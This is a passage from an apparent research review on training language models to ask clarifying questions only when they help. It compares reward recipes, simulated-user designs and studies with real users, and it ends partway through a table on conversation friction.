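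Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, who designed INTENT-SIM, changed the labels instead. In "Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions" (2024), they and Bradley Knox simulated several users who asked the same ambiguous question but meant different things by it. Each user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered. They labeled as preferred the response that best led each user to the answer they expected. Models trained on these labels scored 5% higher on answer quality than models trained on ordinary labels, and were 3% more accurate in judging when to ask.

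STaR-GATE, by Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues (2024), was another early remedy. A model questioned simulated people across 25,500 combinations of person and task. A second model, which knew each person's preferences, wrote an ideal response for each combination. The first model then trained on the conversations that made the ideal response most probable, and repeated the process. After two rounds, its final responses beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks.

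Both methods score a question by the result it leads to, which removes the bias towards immediate answers but doesn't by itself teach a model to avoid unnecessary questions. If the reward measures only the quality of the result, asking scores p/2 higher than picking. For a user who doesn't mind, p is 0 and the two responses score the same, so training doesn't discourage asking.

### CIGAsk: credit for useful replies and a bonus for timing

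STaR-GATE keeps or discards whole conversations, so it cannot separately credit the clarifying question that helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses this with a method called CIGAsk. A typical training question is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", asked about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019.

The reward has three parts:

reward = F1 + 0.3 × IG + bonus.

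F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one. IG measures how far the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer:

IG = ln P(correct answer, given the conversation) − ln P(correct answer, given the conversation without the reply).

Suppose the model asks which year the user means, and the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 10% to 40%. IG is then ln 4, or about 1.39, and the reward for the question is 0.42. If the model instead makes a vague request for more context and the user replies "I'm asking about the operating loss carryforward", the model learns nothing new and the reward is roughly zero.

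The bonus depends on a label that says whether the question is ambiguous.

| Label | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The main test uses PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o plays the user. The table shows what each part of the reward contributed for a model with 7 billion parameters.

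| Training | F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for F1 | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| F1 and IG | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| F1 and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The second row shows that a reward for the final answer can be too weak a signal, even when the reward covers the whole conversation. The model never asked questions at first, so training had few to reinforce. Most of the increase in questions came from the bonus, and IG made the questions more useful.

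If 16% of 1,000 questions were ambiguous, the full version would ask about 140 useful clarifying questions and 218 needless ones, so Li, Wu and Meng are generous in calling the result strong selectivity. The same recipe did much better on another base model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones. With the same mix of questions, that would be about 130 useful questions and 26 needless ones. Each result comes from a single training run, and changing the bonus to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered F1 to about 0.70, so some of the variation may be chance.

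The probabilities in IG come from a frozen copy of the model. When Li, Wu and Meng used the model being trained instead, F1 fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions. They attribute this to the model scoring its own questions while training changes how it scores them.

Like the labels in AmbigQA and ClariQ, this label marks whether a request is ambiguous, but not whether the ambiguity matters to the user. If she would be happy with an answer to either reading, a clarifying question can't improve her result, but the conversation still gets a bonus of 0.3 if it includes one and a penalty of 0.3 if it doesn't. CIGAsk would therefore train the model to ask her.

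In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure without the bonus. They train a small model that watches a customer-service agent and can step in with a question. The model is rewarded for how much its question raises the likelihood of the user's true goal, and it gets zero for staying silent. The simulated user reveals details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because a more talkative one would let the model earn rewards with vague questions.

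Their comparison shows the danger of rewarding questions that only look good. With one agent, average success was 15.4% without clarification and 17.8% with the trained questioner, which asked 1.3 questions per task. When the reward was instead a language model's rating of each question, success fell to 13.2% and the questioner asked 2.9 questions per task. The tests cover 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so each gap is only a few tasks. In their scheme, asking an indifferent user a question earns about zero, the same as staying silent.

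### Which missing details matter in software work

A reward could also favour questions about the kinds of detail that usually matter. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, first measured which kinds matter for programming agents. They took complete reports of software problems, removed one to three types of information from each, and had an agent attempt 700 of the shortened versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

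They split the effect among the types using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of problems when it has neither the error message nor the version number, 35% with the message alone, 25% with the version alone and 44% with both. The message adds 15 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17. The version adds 5 or 9, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full gain of 24 points.

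With six types of information there are many more orders to average over, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues fitted a model that predicts success from the types present and used it to calculate the values. Error information had the highest value. Version details had a fairly high value, though they were missing from only 3% of the unclear reports studied. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

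The researchers then studied which questions a user can answer. GPT-5 and a smaller model wrote questions about 500 shortened reports, and a question counted as answerable if the answer was in the complete report but not in the shortened one. "Share the stack trace" was typical of the answerable questions because it asks for something the user can copy from the screen, while "What is the middleware execution order?" was typical of the rest.

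The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions whose answers the report does not already contain
- the share that are not generic or repetitive
- the share that the user can answer
- the average weight of the types of information requested, based on the Shapley values.

A set that fails an early check gets no credit for the later ones. Otherwise, a question about something already in the report would score well on answerability because it is easy to answer.

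Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,000 example sets of questions, and then with this reward on 1,000 further reports. The same programming agent then worked on 250 test problems using the answers to each model's questions.

| Source of questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| Model trained on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
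| Reward without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Reward without importance weights | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| None, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model solved only three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that importance weights changed what a model asked about.

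Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable. The trained model asked roughly two questions per problem that the user could not answer or had already answered, and GPT-5 asked roughly three.

The answerability score also discourages some questions to indifferent users, though Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not design it for that. If the complete report doesn't mention a detail, the user may not know the answer or may not mind. Questions about that detail count as unanswerable in both cases and lower the reward, so the model can learn to avoid them without learning to recognise indifference. Every training report has something missing, so the model does not learn from this reward to ask nothing when a report is complete.

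### CLEAT: comparing asking with going ahead

The recipes so far score a question by information, labels or categories. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure its effect on the result directly. From the same point in a conversation, they run several continuations in which the agent asks a given question and several in which it carries on by itself. The value of the question is the difference:

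value = average result after asking − average result after carrying on.

In their example, an agent must choose between two flights by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about her but can't affect the choice, so the question has zero value. The answer to a question about her arrival deadline, however, could determine which flight to choose.

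A separate predictor, called the controller, learns from these differences, and the agent learns from the same runs. The two have to learn together because questions become more valuable as the agent gets better at using answers and less valuable as it gets better at guessing. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It succeeded in 63.7% of travel-planning tasks, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative, but two of its other leads were under one point and within the variation between runs. Huang and colleagues also tried using information gain to choose which questions to explore in training. In two of six settings, this did worse than choosing without it.

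CLEAT's measure is the closest of these to the value of information in decision theory, and it is correctly zero for an indifferent user, since asking would bring no improvement. A weakness is that the threshold for asking is also zero, so small errors in the controller's estimates can lead it to ask worthless questions. If five possible questions are all worthless and the controller's errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that at least one question appears to have a positive value, and that the controller therefore asks it, is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. Subtracting a penalty for each question would filter out most of these errors, but CLEAT includes a penalty only where the benchmark specifies one.

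### CLAIM: labels from disagreement between models

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) describes a way to label training data without human annotators. Five language models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. The entropy is zero if all five answers agree and about 0.50 (using natural logarithms) if one differs. Requests that score above 0.45 are marked as needing clarification, so one differing answer is enough.

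Another model judges separately whether the request lacks essential information. The two judgements conflicted for 52% of the training requests, and a further model decided those cases. When a request needs a question, the system writes three, simulates the replies, and keeps the question that most reduces the disagreement. Yang and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples made this way, first by imitation and then with a reward for matching the labels.

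The trained model correctly judged whether to ask 65.2% of the time on CLAMBER, a test in which half of the requests need clarification. An earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples scored 64.2%. On another test, IN3, CLAIM scored 87.0%, but a system that always asked would have scored 88%, because that is the share of requests that need clarification. Always asking would also have beaten CLEAT's 84% on IN3, assuming CLEAT was tested on the same requests.

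Like other entropy measures, this one does not show whether the user cares which answer they get. Five models may recommend five different coffee shops, any of which would do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some requests with high disagreement can be answered under reasonable assumptions, which is one reason for the second judgement. But that judgement is about whether information is missing, and a request can omit many details that the user doesn't care about.

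### Recovering the hidden details of a picture

M R and colleagues, whose example of a family at breakfast appeared earlier, published the most complete of these experiments in October 2026. They trained an assistant to ask questions about pictures, then tested it with people.

The training data starts from 2,000 detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model splits each description into separate facts. Each fact gets an importance weight from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the background a blue sky?" M R and colleagues kept the 479 descriptions with at least 20 facts and reserved 78 of them for testing.

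For each description, the procedure is as follows.

1. A program hides between 1 and 15 facts, choosing important ones more often.
2. A language model turns the remaining facts into a short request.
3. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user who can see the complete description.
4. The assistant writes a full description of the picture it thinks the user wants.
5. A judge checks which of the hidden facts appear in it.

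The score, called *recovered utility*, is

(sum of weights of the hidden facts recovered) / (sum of weights of all hidden facts).

During training, every weight was 1, so the reward was the share of hidden facts recovered. The assistant held 32 conversations about each request, and training favoured those that scored above the average for that request. An easily guessed fact appears in most of the 32 descriptions, so it also raises the average and does little to lift any one conversation above it.

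M R and colleagues trained one assistant with patient users, who answered as many questions as there were hidden facts, and another with users who could stop early. For the impatient users, the chance that patience ran out by question b of a possible B was

(b/B)^1.5.

With ten possible questions, about 35% of these users would stop within the first five. The assistant did not know the limit, so it had a reason to ask its best questions early.

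| Share of hidden facts recovered | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden fact, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Same limit, impatient user | not given | 69.1% | 65.9% |

The trained assistants improved almost entirely by asking better questions and were hardly better at guessing. Training with impatient users did not help, even when the test users were impatient too.

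Training also did not teach the assistants when to stop. The reward taught them which questions to ask, but they always asked a set number during training. When M R and colleagues later let them decide when to stop, both trained assistants tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden facts.

The trained assistants also learned to ask broader questions. The untrained assistant typically asked questions like "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained one preferred questions like "What should be included in the background?" In an audit of the patient-trained assistant, 31% of the simulated user's answers revealed two or more hidden facts, although the user was instructed to give one at a time. The audit also found that the user rarely volunteered facts unrelated to the question, so the assistant was still getting what it asked for.

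### The study with 76 people

The preregistered study tested whether these habits help real users. M R and colleagues analysed 456 rounds from 76 participants, who each completed three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the one trained on patient users. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they wanted. An image generator then made one picture from the assistant's description. Participants were promised a bonus for pictures close to the original.

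| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the picture | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result came to the original than the participant's first request did, on a scale where identical items score 1. Both gains roughly doubled but are still small. The advantage was clearest when participants answered three to five questions and was not statistically significant when they answered none or one, which supports the view that the questions caused it.

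The study also shows why the number of questions is a poor measure of the burden on users. Participants answered about two fewer questions, but each question was about 21 words longer and each answer 17 words longer, after statistical adjustment. The rounds were still shorter overall because they had fewer exchanges. Participants did not rate how tiring the conversation was or how much they liked the picture.

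This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can carry over to people who know exactly what they want. But participants had little reason to be indifferent, because they had the photograph in front of them and a bonus to earn, so any difference from the photograph could count against them. M R and colleagues acknowledge that real users may change their preferences, tolerate some variation or want the assistant to make some decisions, and that these cases need further experiments.

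### Did the reward teach importance?

The reward did not use the importance weights, though using them could have taught the assistant to ask first about what matters most. The weights affected training only through the choice of which facts to hide. M R and colleagues checked whether leaving them out of the reward mattered by scoring every test conversation with and without them, and found that the two scores had a correlation of at least 0.985, as mentioned earlier.

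One of the test pictures, a photograph of a caution sign, helps to explain this. Its eight hidden facts have weights of 0.9 for the horse and buggy on the sign, 0.7 for four others, 0.6 for two and 0.5 for a tree, which total 5.4. An assistant that recovers the four most important facts scores 3.0/5.4, or 56%, and one that recovers the four least important scores 2.4/5.4, or 44%. The unweighted score is 50% for both. Even an assistant with perfect priorities would therefore get a weighted score only a few points from its unweighted one, so the two scores would correlate closely whether or not the assistant had learned what matters.

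The average gap between the weighted and unweighted scores is more informative, because an assistant that favours important facts will have a higher weighted score. For the caution sign, recovering the most important half of the facts would give a gap of 0.056. Across all 15 test conditions, the average gap was 0.007 and the largest was 0.014. The assistants recovered important facts slightly more often, but there is little sign that training gave them strong priorities.

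Training on the weighted score might not have changed much either, because the hidden facts had such similar weights. The result would be different if some facts had a weight of zero. Suppose a user cares about only two of eight hidden facts, and an assistant recovers four of the other six. Its unweighted score is 50%, but its weighted score is 0%. Rewarding the weighted score in cases like this could teach an assistant to tell indifference from ignorance.

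When the assistant asks about something the original description leaves out, the simulated user replies that they have no preference, which is a form of indifference. Because the number of questions is limited, asking one of these can mean the assistant recovers one fewer fact. With eight questions for eight facts, that is a loss of up to 12.5 points. After training, 15% of the user's answers still expressed no preference. There is no matching figure for the untrained assistant, so it is unclear whether training reduced this share.

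### What the reward would need

To teach a model to tell indifference from ignorance, training must include cases where the user doesn't mind, or the model can assume that every unspecified detail matters. The reward must also include a realistic penalty for every question and a further penalty for asking when the user doesn't mind, because otherwise needless questions don't lower the model's reward.

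| Recipe | Users who do not mind | Penalty for asking them | Cost of each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | None labelled | Only if the question is labelled clear | None in the main reward |
| Deng and colleagues | None labelled | None | None |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Grouped with users who do not know | Lower answerability score | None |
| CLEAT | Possible, with a value of zero | None of its own | Only if the benchmark sets one |
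| CLAIM | None labelled | Only if the label says to answer | None |
| M R and colleagues | Only for facts outside the description | Loss of a limited question | A limit on questions, no direct charge |

The self-play method of Berant and colleagues adds the missing penalty for asking questions. The model's instructions state a penalty for each question it asks and each word it writes, and training subtracts the total from the reward. The trained model asks less as the penalty per question rises. It also adjusts to penalties it did not see in training, so a developer can set the penalty for a busy user without retraining the model. However, the simulated users always have a particular meaning in mind, so the method teaches the model how useful a question must be to justify asking it, but not how to recognize when a user has no preference.

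The mix of training cases matters as much as the reward because it teaches the model what share of users care about a missing detail. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the model should ask only when that share is above 10%. If a designer hides only details that matter, the share in training is 100% and the model learns to ask every time, even if only 5% of real users care and it should pick an option without asking. In all six recipes in the table, the share depends on how the designers built or labelled the data, and none of them measured it among real users.

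## Simulated users: can a model play someone who does not mind

In most of the experiments described so far, a language model played the user. Training a model to ask useful questions takes thousands of conversations, which would be too expensive to hold with real people. A fair comparison of two assistants also needs users who want exactly the same thing both times, and real people vary too much for that. What we can learn about indifference from these experiments therefore depends on how a model plays someone who doesn't mind.

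### Building a simulated user

A designer usually writes three things: a hidden list of preferences, a rule for revealing them, and a reply for questions about anything else.

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who want different explanations of the same problem. Each user is an invented person with a personality and a field of expertise. A language model selects which attributes of an explanation, such as technical jargon or empathy, matter to that person for that problem. Each selected attribute gets a preferred level and a weight. The other attributes don't affect the score, so the user is in effect indifferent to them.

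People sometimes disagree about which attributes are relevant. Li and colleagues had three annotators label ten supposedly relevant and ten supposedly irrelevant attributes in each of 20 scenarios. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Accuracy against the majority vote was 61.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The answer key's labels for what a user does and does not care about are therefore rather uncertain.

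*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of user to test CAPE, a system for assistants that know nothing about a user's history. CAPE learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences go together, then uses each answer to revise its guesses about the user's other preferences. It chooses among 15 questions per task, and users care about only two to four attributes on average, so a random question has roughly a 13% to 27% chance of being about one of them. This range is partly a result of the researchers' decision to remove attributes that came up in at least 10% of tasks.

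After five questions, CAPE achieved 77% to 87% of the improvement that comes from knowing every preference. A method that asked nothing and assumed each user had average preferences achieved 72% to 82%. The questions added only about 4 to 6 percentage points, and choosing them at random lowered the score by 0.01 on a five-point scale.

### The reply to every other question

Bose and colleagues' instructions give the simulated user two replies for when an assistant asks about something outside the user's list: "I don't have a strong preference about that" and "I'm not sure, whatever you think is best". The first expresses indifference, but the second could equally come from someone who hasn't decided. The instructions give no rule for choosing between them. In one published conversation, the same user gives each reply twice, always about attributes missing from his list.

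The simulated user's hidden state is the same behind both replies, so an assistant can't learn anything from which one it hears. In this simulation, it is always safe to go ahead after "I'm not sure". But suppose that 30% of real people who say this do care about the result. In the earlier example, where the burden of a question is a twentieth of what is at stake, the assistant should then keep trying to find out what they want, perhaps by showing examples, but it would have learned from the simulation to stop.

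Dutta and colleagues have their simulated user reply "Please proceed with your best judgment", which leaves the decision to the assistant without revealing whether the user minds. For comparison, they also built a simpler simulated user whose reply begins "I have no preferences". This clearly expresses indifference, but taken literally it covers every detail, including listed ones the assistant has not asked about yet. An assistant that believed this reply would stop asking too soon.

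Very similar replies can also mean opposite things in different tests. In the dismissive-reply test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the user still needed one particular answer. In *ACCORD* (2026), which tests shopping and travel agents, a user who deflects a question may want a certain feature as soon as the agent mentions it.

| Simulated user | Reply | What lies behind it | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
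| Dutta and colleagues | "Please proceed with your best judgment" | Any reasonable choice will do | Pick |
| Bose and colleagues | "I'm not sure, whatever you think is best" | The detail does not affect the score | Pick |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | "Not sure, whatever you think is right" | Only one answer is right | Ask again or hedge |
| *ACCORD* | A deflection | She has not heard of the feature yet | Describe what is available |

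An assistant trained in any one of these settings would learn a rule that fails in another.

Some simulated users also state preferences they are not supposed to have. Bose and colleagues instruct theirs to give a reasonable answer in character when a question relates to the user's background but not to the user's list of preferences. One of their users is a meticulous violin maker who wants two things from a medical explanation: symptoms grouped into patterns, and control over the pace. When an assistant asks how much he wants a focus on preventing errors, he answers 5 out of 5. A real craftsman might well say that, but an assistant that acts on it gains nothing, because preventing errors isn't on his list.

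The opposite loss happens when the assistant writes down what it has learned. One of the systems that Bose and colleagues compare with CAPE is instructed to leave out any attribute for which the user expressed no strong preference. The model that writes the explanation then treats that attribute as if nobody had asked about it. Annotators of booking conversations made the same error when they entered "none" instead of "dontcare".

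### The neutrality gap

A simulated user that only quotes from a list never has to act indifferent, but many simulated users also have to choose between products, and then saying they don't mind is not enough. In September 2026, Ren and colleagues, whose phone-case example appeared earlier, tested whether a model's choices reflect an instruction to be indifferent.

They describe a user to a model and vary one trait, such as whether the user likes risk. The model then says which of two phone cases the user would take, a vivid tangerine one or a muted pewter one, when both have the same price and fit. The description handles colour in one of three ways:

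- Unstated: it does not mention colour.
- Directional: the user strongly prefers muted finishes, or strongly prefers vivid ones.
- Neutral: the user has no consistent leaning.

With two options, their measure of sensitivity is

S = |P(tangerine, if the user likes risk) − P(tangerine, if the user avoids risk)|.

If the model chooses tangerine 80% of the time for the first user and 50% for the second, S is 0.30. Favouring tangerine, however strongly, does not raise S if the model does so equally for both users. Ren and colleagues count a case as shifted when S is above 0.15.

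They tested five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on 477 held-out cases. Between 0% and 3.6% of cases shifted when the description stated a direction, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% when it stated that the user had no preference. They call this difference the *neutrality gap*. With a threshold of 0.50, 27% to 60% of the neutral cases would still count as shifted, so the gap does not depend on a strict threshold.

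The 477 cases reuse only 40 questions, so a second test on 160 newly written questions adds important support. In that test, 51% to 81% of neutral questions shifted, compared with at most one in 320 comparisons when the description stated a direction.

The shifts mostly followed associations the models already had. In 1,240 cases, a model shifted both when colour was unstated and when the user was neutral, and in 1,237 of those it shifted in the same direction both times. How often the models shifted depended on the association. Every model in the second test shifted on all 40 questions about vivid and muted colours. On questions about red and blue of equal intensity, two models shifted on at most three of 40, while two others shifted on at least 33.

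These shifts can mislead a researcher even though an indifferent user is happy with either phone case. In another experiment, the models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one for users with no colour preference, and were told that the brochure colours were random. Liking risk raised the chance of choosing the volatile fund by an average of 95.0 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, but by only 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. Three of the five models caused this gap, and the other two showed almost none.

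Tests of assistants could have the same problem. A simulated office worker who doesn't mind which floor she is on may choose the top floor more often if her description calls her ambitious. An assistant trained on her choices would learn to predict a preference she doesn't have.

One objection is that real people may behave like this too. Someone who loves risk and has no view on colours might still choose the tangerine case more often than a cautious person. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they compare the models with the description, not with human behaviour. Their results are strong evidence that researchers can't make these models indifferent by telling them to be, but they don't show how far the models differ from people.

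### Offering "indifferent" as an answer

The models had usually understood the description. Ren and colleagues also asked them what it stated about the user's preference, with "indifferent" and "not stated" among the possible answers. Five models reliably gave the right answer in 777 of 800 neutral comparisons, but their choices still shifted in 515 of those 777. When the description left the preference out, they reliably answered "not stated" in only 428 of 800 comparisons. These models were much better at recognising stated indifference than at recognising that no preference had been stated.

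In a further test, the models could choose either option, answer that the user was indifferent, or answer that there was not enough information. The table shows the results for vivid and muted colours when the user was described as indifferent. The last column shows how much of the risk trait's usual effect remained on questions that were actually about risk.

| Model | Shift with two options | Shift with four answers | Answered "indifferent" | Effect of risk trait kept |
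|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 | 0.08 | 89% | 95% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.25 | 86% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 35% | 97% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 99% | 29% |

The extra answers helped four of the five models, although the two shifts aren't strictly comparable because the answer options differ. Gemma 2 still gave almost entirely different answers for the two users, even though "indifferent" was right for both. OLMo 2 has the smallest shift, but it also mostly stopped responding to the risk trait, probably because it answered "indifferent" to questions on which the user had a preference.

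With the other three pairs of attributes, every model answered "indifferent" at least 83% of the time. The models almost never did so when the description stated a direction. A simulated user that is allowed to answer "either" is therefore a better stand-in for an indifferent person than one that must choose, at least with most of these models.

### Why stating a direction works better

Language models use *attention* to draw on earlier words while they process later ones. The risk trait could therefore affect the colour choice in two ways. The model might mix the trait into the sentence about neutrality while processing the description, or it might draw on the trait later, when comparing the phone cases.

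Ren and colleagues blocked each route in turn on 80 questions. Blocking the first raised the average shift from 0.33 to 0.40, while blocking the second lowered it to 0.07, so most of the influence enters when the model compares the options. But answering questions about risk depends on the same route. Fully blocking it left only about 3% of the trait's effect on those questions. Blocking only the most influential fifth of the components involved lowered the shift to 0.10 and kept 52% of the effect.

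They then tested why a stated direction prevents the shift. They replaced the internal values that the model computes for the neutral sentence with those for "prefers muted finishes", leaving the model's attention unchanged. The average shift fell to 0.02. A stated preference favours one option so strongly that the risk trait hardly matters, whereas a neutral sentence favours neither, so even a weak association can decide the choice.

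Rewording the instruction did not solve this. Ren and colleagues tried several ways of expressing indifference, gave the user longer life stories, and added explicit warnings not to infer unrelated tastes. They also told two models that the user takes whichever option comes first when only the neutral attribute differs. This instruction reduced the shifts, but they still exceeded the threshold on 6 to 18 of the 20 questions in each set. A designer could avoid the problem by having an ordinary program, instead of the language model, make the indifferent user's choices at random.

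### Preferences that appear during the conversation

UserBench, which Cheng Qian and colleagues released in 2025, tests agents on travel bookings. Its simulated users begin with a vague goal and reveal their preferences gradually, often through hints. Even the best models in the original test uncovered fewer than 30% of these preferences by asking.

*ACCORD* takes its travel tasks from UserBench and adds shopping tasks. Its simulated users have four kinds of preference, each with a rule for when the user reveals it. A second model checks every simulated user's reply against these rules, and the first model rewrites any reply that breaks them. The table gives examples from a user buying protein powder, with the average scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of five models from 2024 and 2025.

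| Kind | Example | What the user reveals, and when | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Gluten-free | The preference, if the agent asks | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft | Non-GMO | That she is flexible, if the agent has difficulty | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | Strawberry flavour | That vanilla will do, if strawberry is unavailable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | A 19-serving pack | The preference, only if the agent mentions that size | 0.23 | 0.65 |

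Soft preferences are the closest *ACCORD* comes to indifference. If the protein powder isn't non-GMO, it still gets 4 points out of 10 on this preference, whereas an indifferent user would give it 10. The high scores for soft preferences come from this partial credit. In the travel tasks, a missed soft preference earns 0.3 to 0.7. If the average is 0.5, a score of 0.93 means the agent met about 86% of soft preferences, almost the same as for hard ones.

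Triggered preferences are meant to be ones the user hasn't formed yet. For example, a traveller may realise that she wants a meal on the flight only when the agent mentions one. This is realistic, but the shopping examples are less convincing because the designers start from a randomly chosen product and turn its unusual features into triggered preferences. Few people would see the number 19 and realise they want exactly that many servings. If the agent asks what size the user wants, the user deflects. The agent might sensibly conclude that any size will do, but it then loses credit for buying 20 servings. Here the test probably records a preference where a real user would be indifferent. The low shopping score is also based on only about 35 triggered preferences.

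*ACCORD* also tried making agents declare, before every action, whether they had an uncertainty to raise with the user. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall shopping score only from 0.711 to 0.715. Llama 3.1 70B's travel score fell from 0.583 to 0.078 because the model asked so many questions that it often ran out of turns before booking anything.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

Yao Dou and colleagues compared simulated and real users in *SimulatorArena* (2025), using 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or a document. When the simulated users had profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of assistants correlated with human ratings at about 0.7, which is good enough for a rough ranking of assistants.

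Preethi Seshadri and colleagues were more critical in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). They had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete customer-service tasks from τ-bench with an AI agent. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Several results in earlier sections are differences of less than nine points, including most of the gains PROUR and CLEAT showed over their closest alternatives.

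Neither study separates people who had a preference from people who had none. The study by M R and colleagues doesn't either, because its participants knew exactly what they wanted.

### Control instead of realism

Dutta and colleagues restrict their simulated user's replies to control what information reaches the assistant, so that other researchers can repeat the test. They do not claim that the simulated user behaves like a person.

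The restricted simulated user works well for its purpose. When the much smaller Phi-4 replaced GPT-5 as the restricted user, the same assistant's measured accuracy barely changed, from 61.7% to 62.2%. With the simpler simulated user, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 45.4%. Phi-4 also made things up in 11% of conversations as the simpler user and in none as the restricted one, according to a model that judged the conversations.

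The neutrality gap is a much smaller problem for a restricted user like this, which doesn't have to make choices in character. This kind of test can reliably show whether an assistant asks about the listed details and no others. It can't show how many details real people leave off their lists, or whether "use your best judgment" means they don't mind. Results from freer simulated users, which choose products or improvise answers, need more caution.

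Designers could make both kinds more informative by recording why a detail is missing from the list. The user might be indifferent, undecided or unaware that the options differ, and each state could have its own reply and effect on the score. As a routine check, designers could also use Ren and colleagues' method of giving the same indifferent user two different personalities to see whether her answers change.

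## Real users, records of live use and developers' rules

Search engines showed clarifying questions to large numbers of real users before chat assistants did. In 2020, Hamed Zamani and colleagues at Microsoft studied Bing's "clarification panes", which appeared above the results with a question about the search and up to five clickable answers. MIMICS, a public dataset they released that year, covers more than 400,000 different searches with a pane. The pane drew recorded clicks in only about one in six of those searches.

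An unclicked pane is hard to interpret. Bing showed its results anyway, so a person who ignored the question may not have minded which meaning Bing used, or may already have seen the link she wanted. Clicks are ambiguous too. Zamani and colleagues found that the position and presentation of the answers influenced what people clicked, so an indifferent person's click can look like a preference.

People will answer many questions when they have a reason to. In an online experiment by Jie Zou and colleagues (2020), people searched for a target product using a system that asked them about the product's features. They were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% of them found the system helpful, but 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. Wrong answers make questions less useful. In the earlier example with options A and B, if 15% of replies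 are wrong, a question adds 0.35p instead of 0.5p. If asking subtracts 0.05, the assistant should then ask only when the chance that the user cares is above about 14%, up from 10%.

A later study by Zou and colleagues (2023) found that good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, while mediocre and poor ones did harm, so some users might have done better with no questions.

But satisfaction is not a reliable sign that a question helped. Clemencia Siro and colleagues (2025) had 73 people answer clarifying questions with and without images. Participants strongly preferred the questions with images but performed better with text alone. The first experiment by Zou and colleagues and the 76-person picture study by M R and colleagues both gave people a target to match, so they show how people treat questions about details that matter, but not how they react when they have no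 preference.

### Friction in a quarter of a million conversations

A much larger study of ordinary use, from Stanford University, is *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample excludes agents such as Claude Code. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not see the conversations. Anthropic had a language model answer set questions about each one, and gave the researchers totals for groups of similar conversations.

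One question was whether the conversation contained *friction*, meaning anything that slowed or blocked the user's progress. The model found friction in 49.7% of conversations. The last column of the table converts the published shares into shares of all conversations.

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user left something out | 18.8% | 9.3% |
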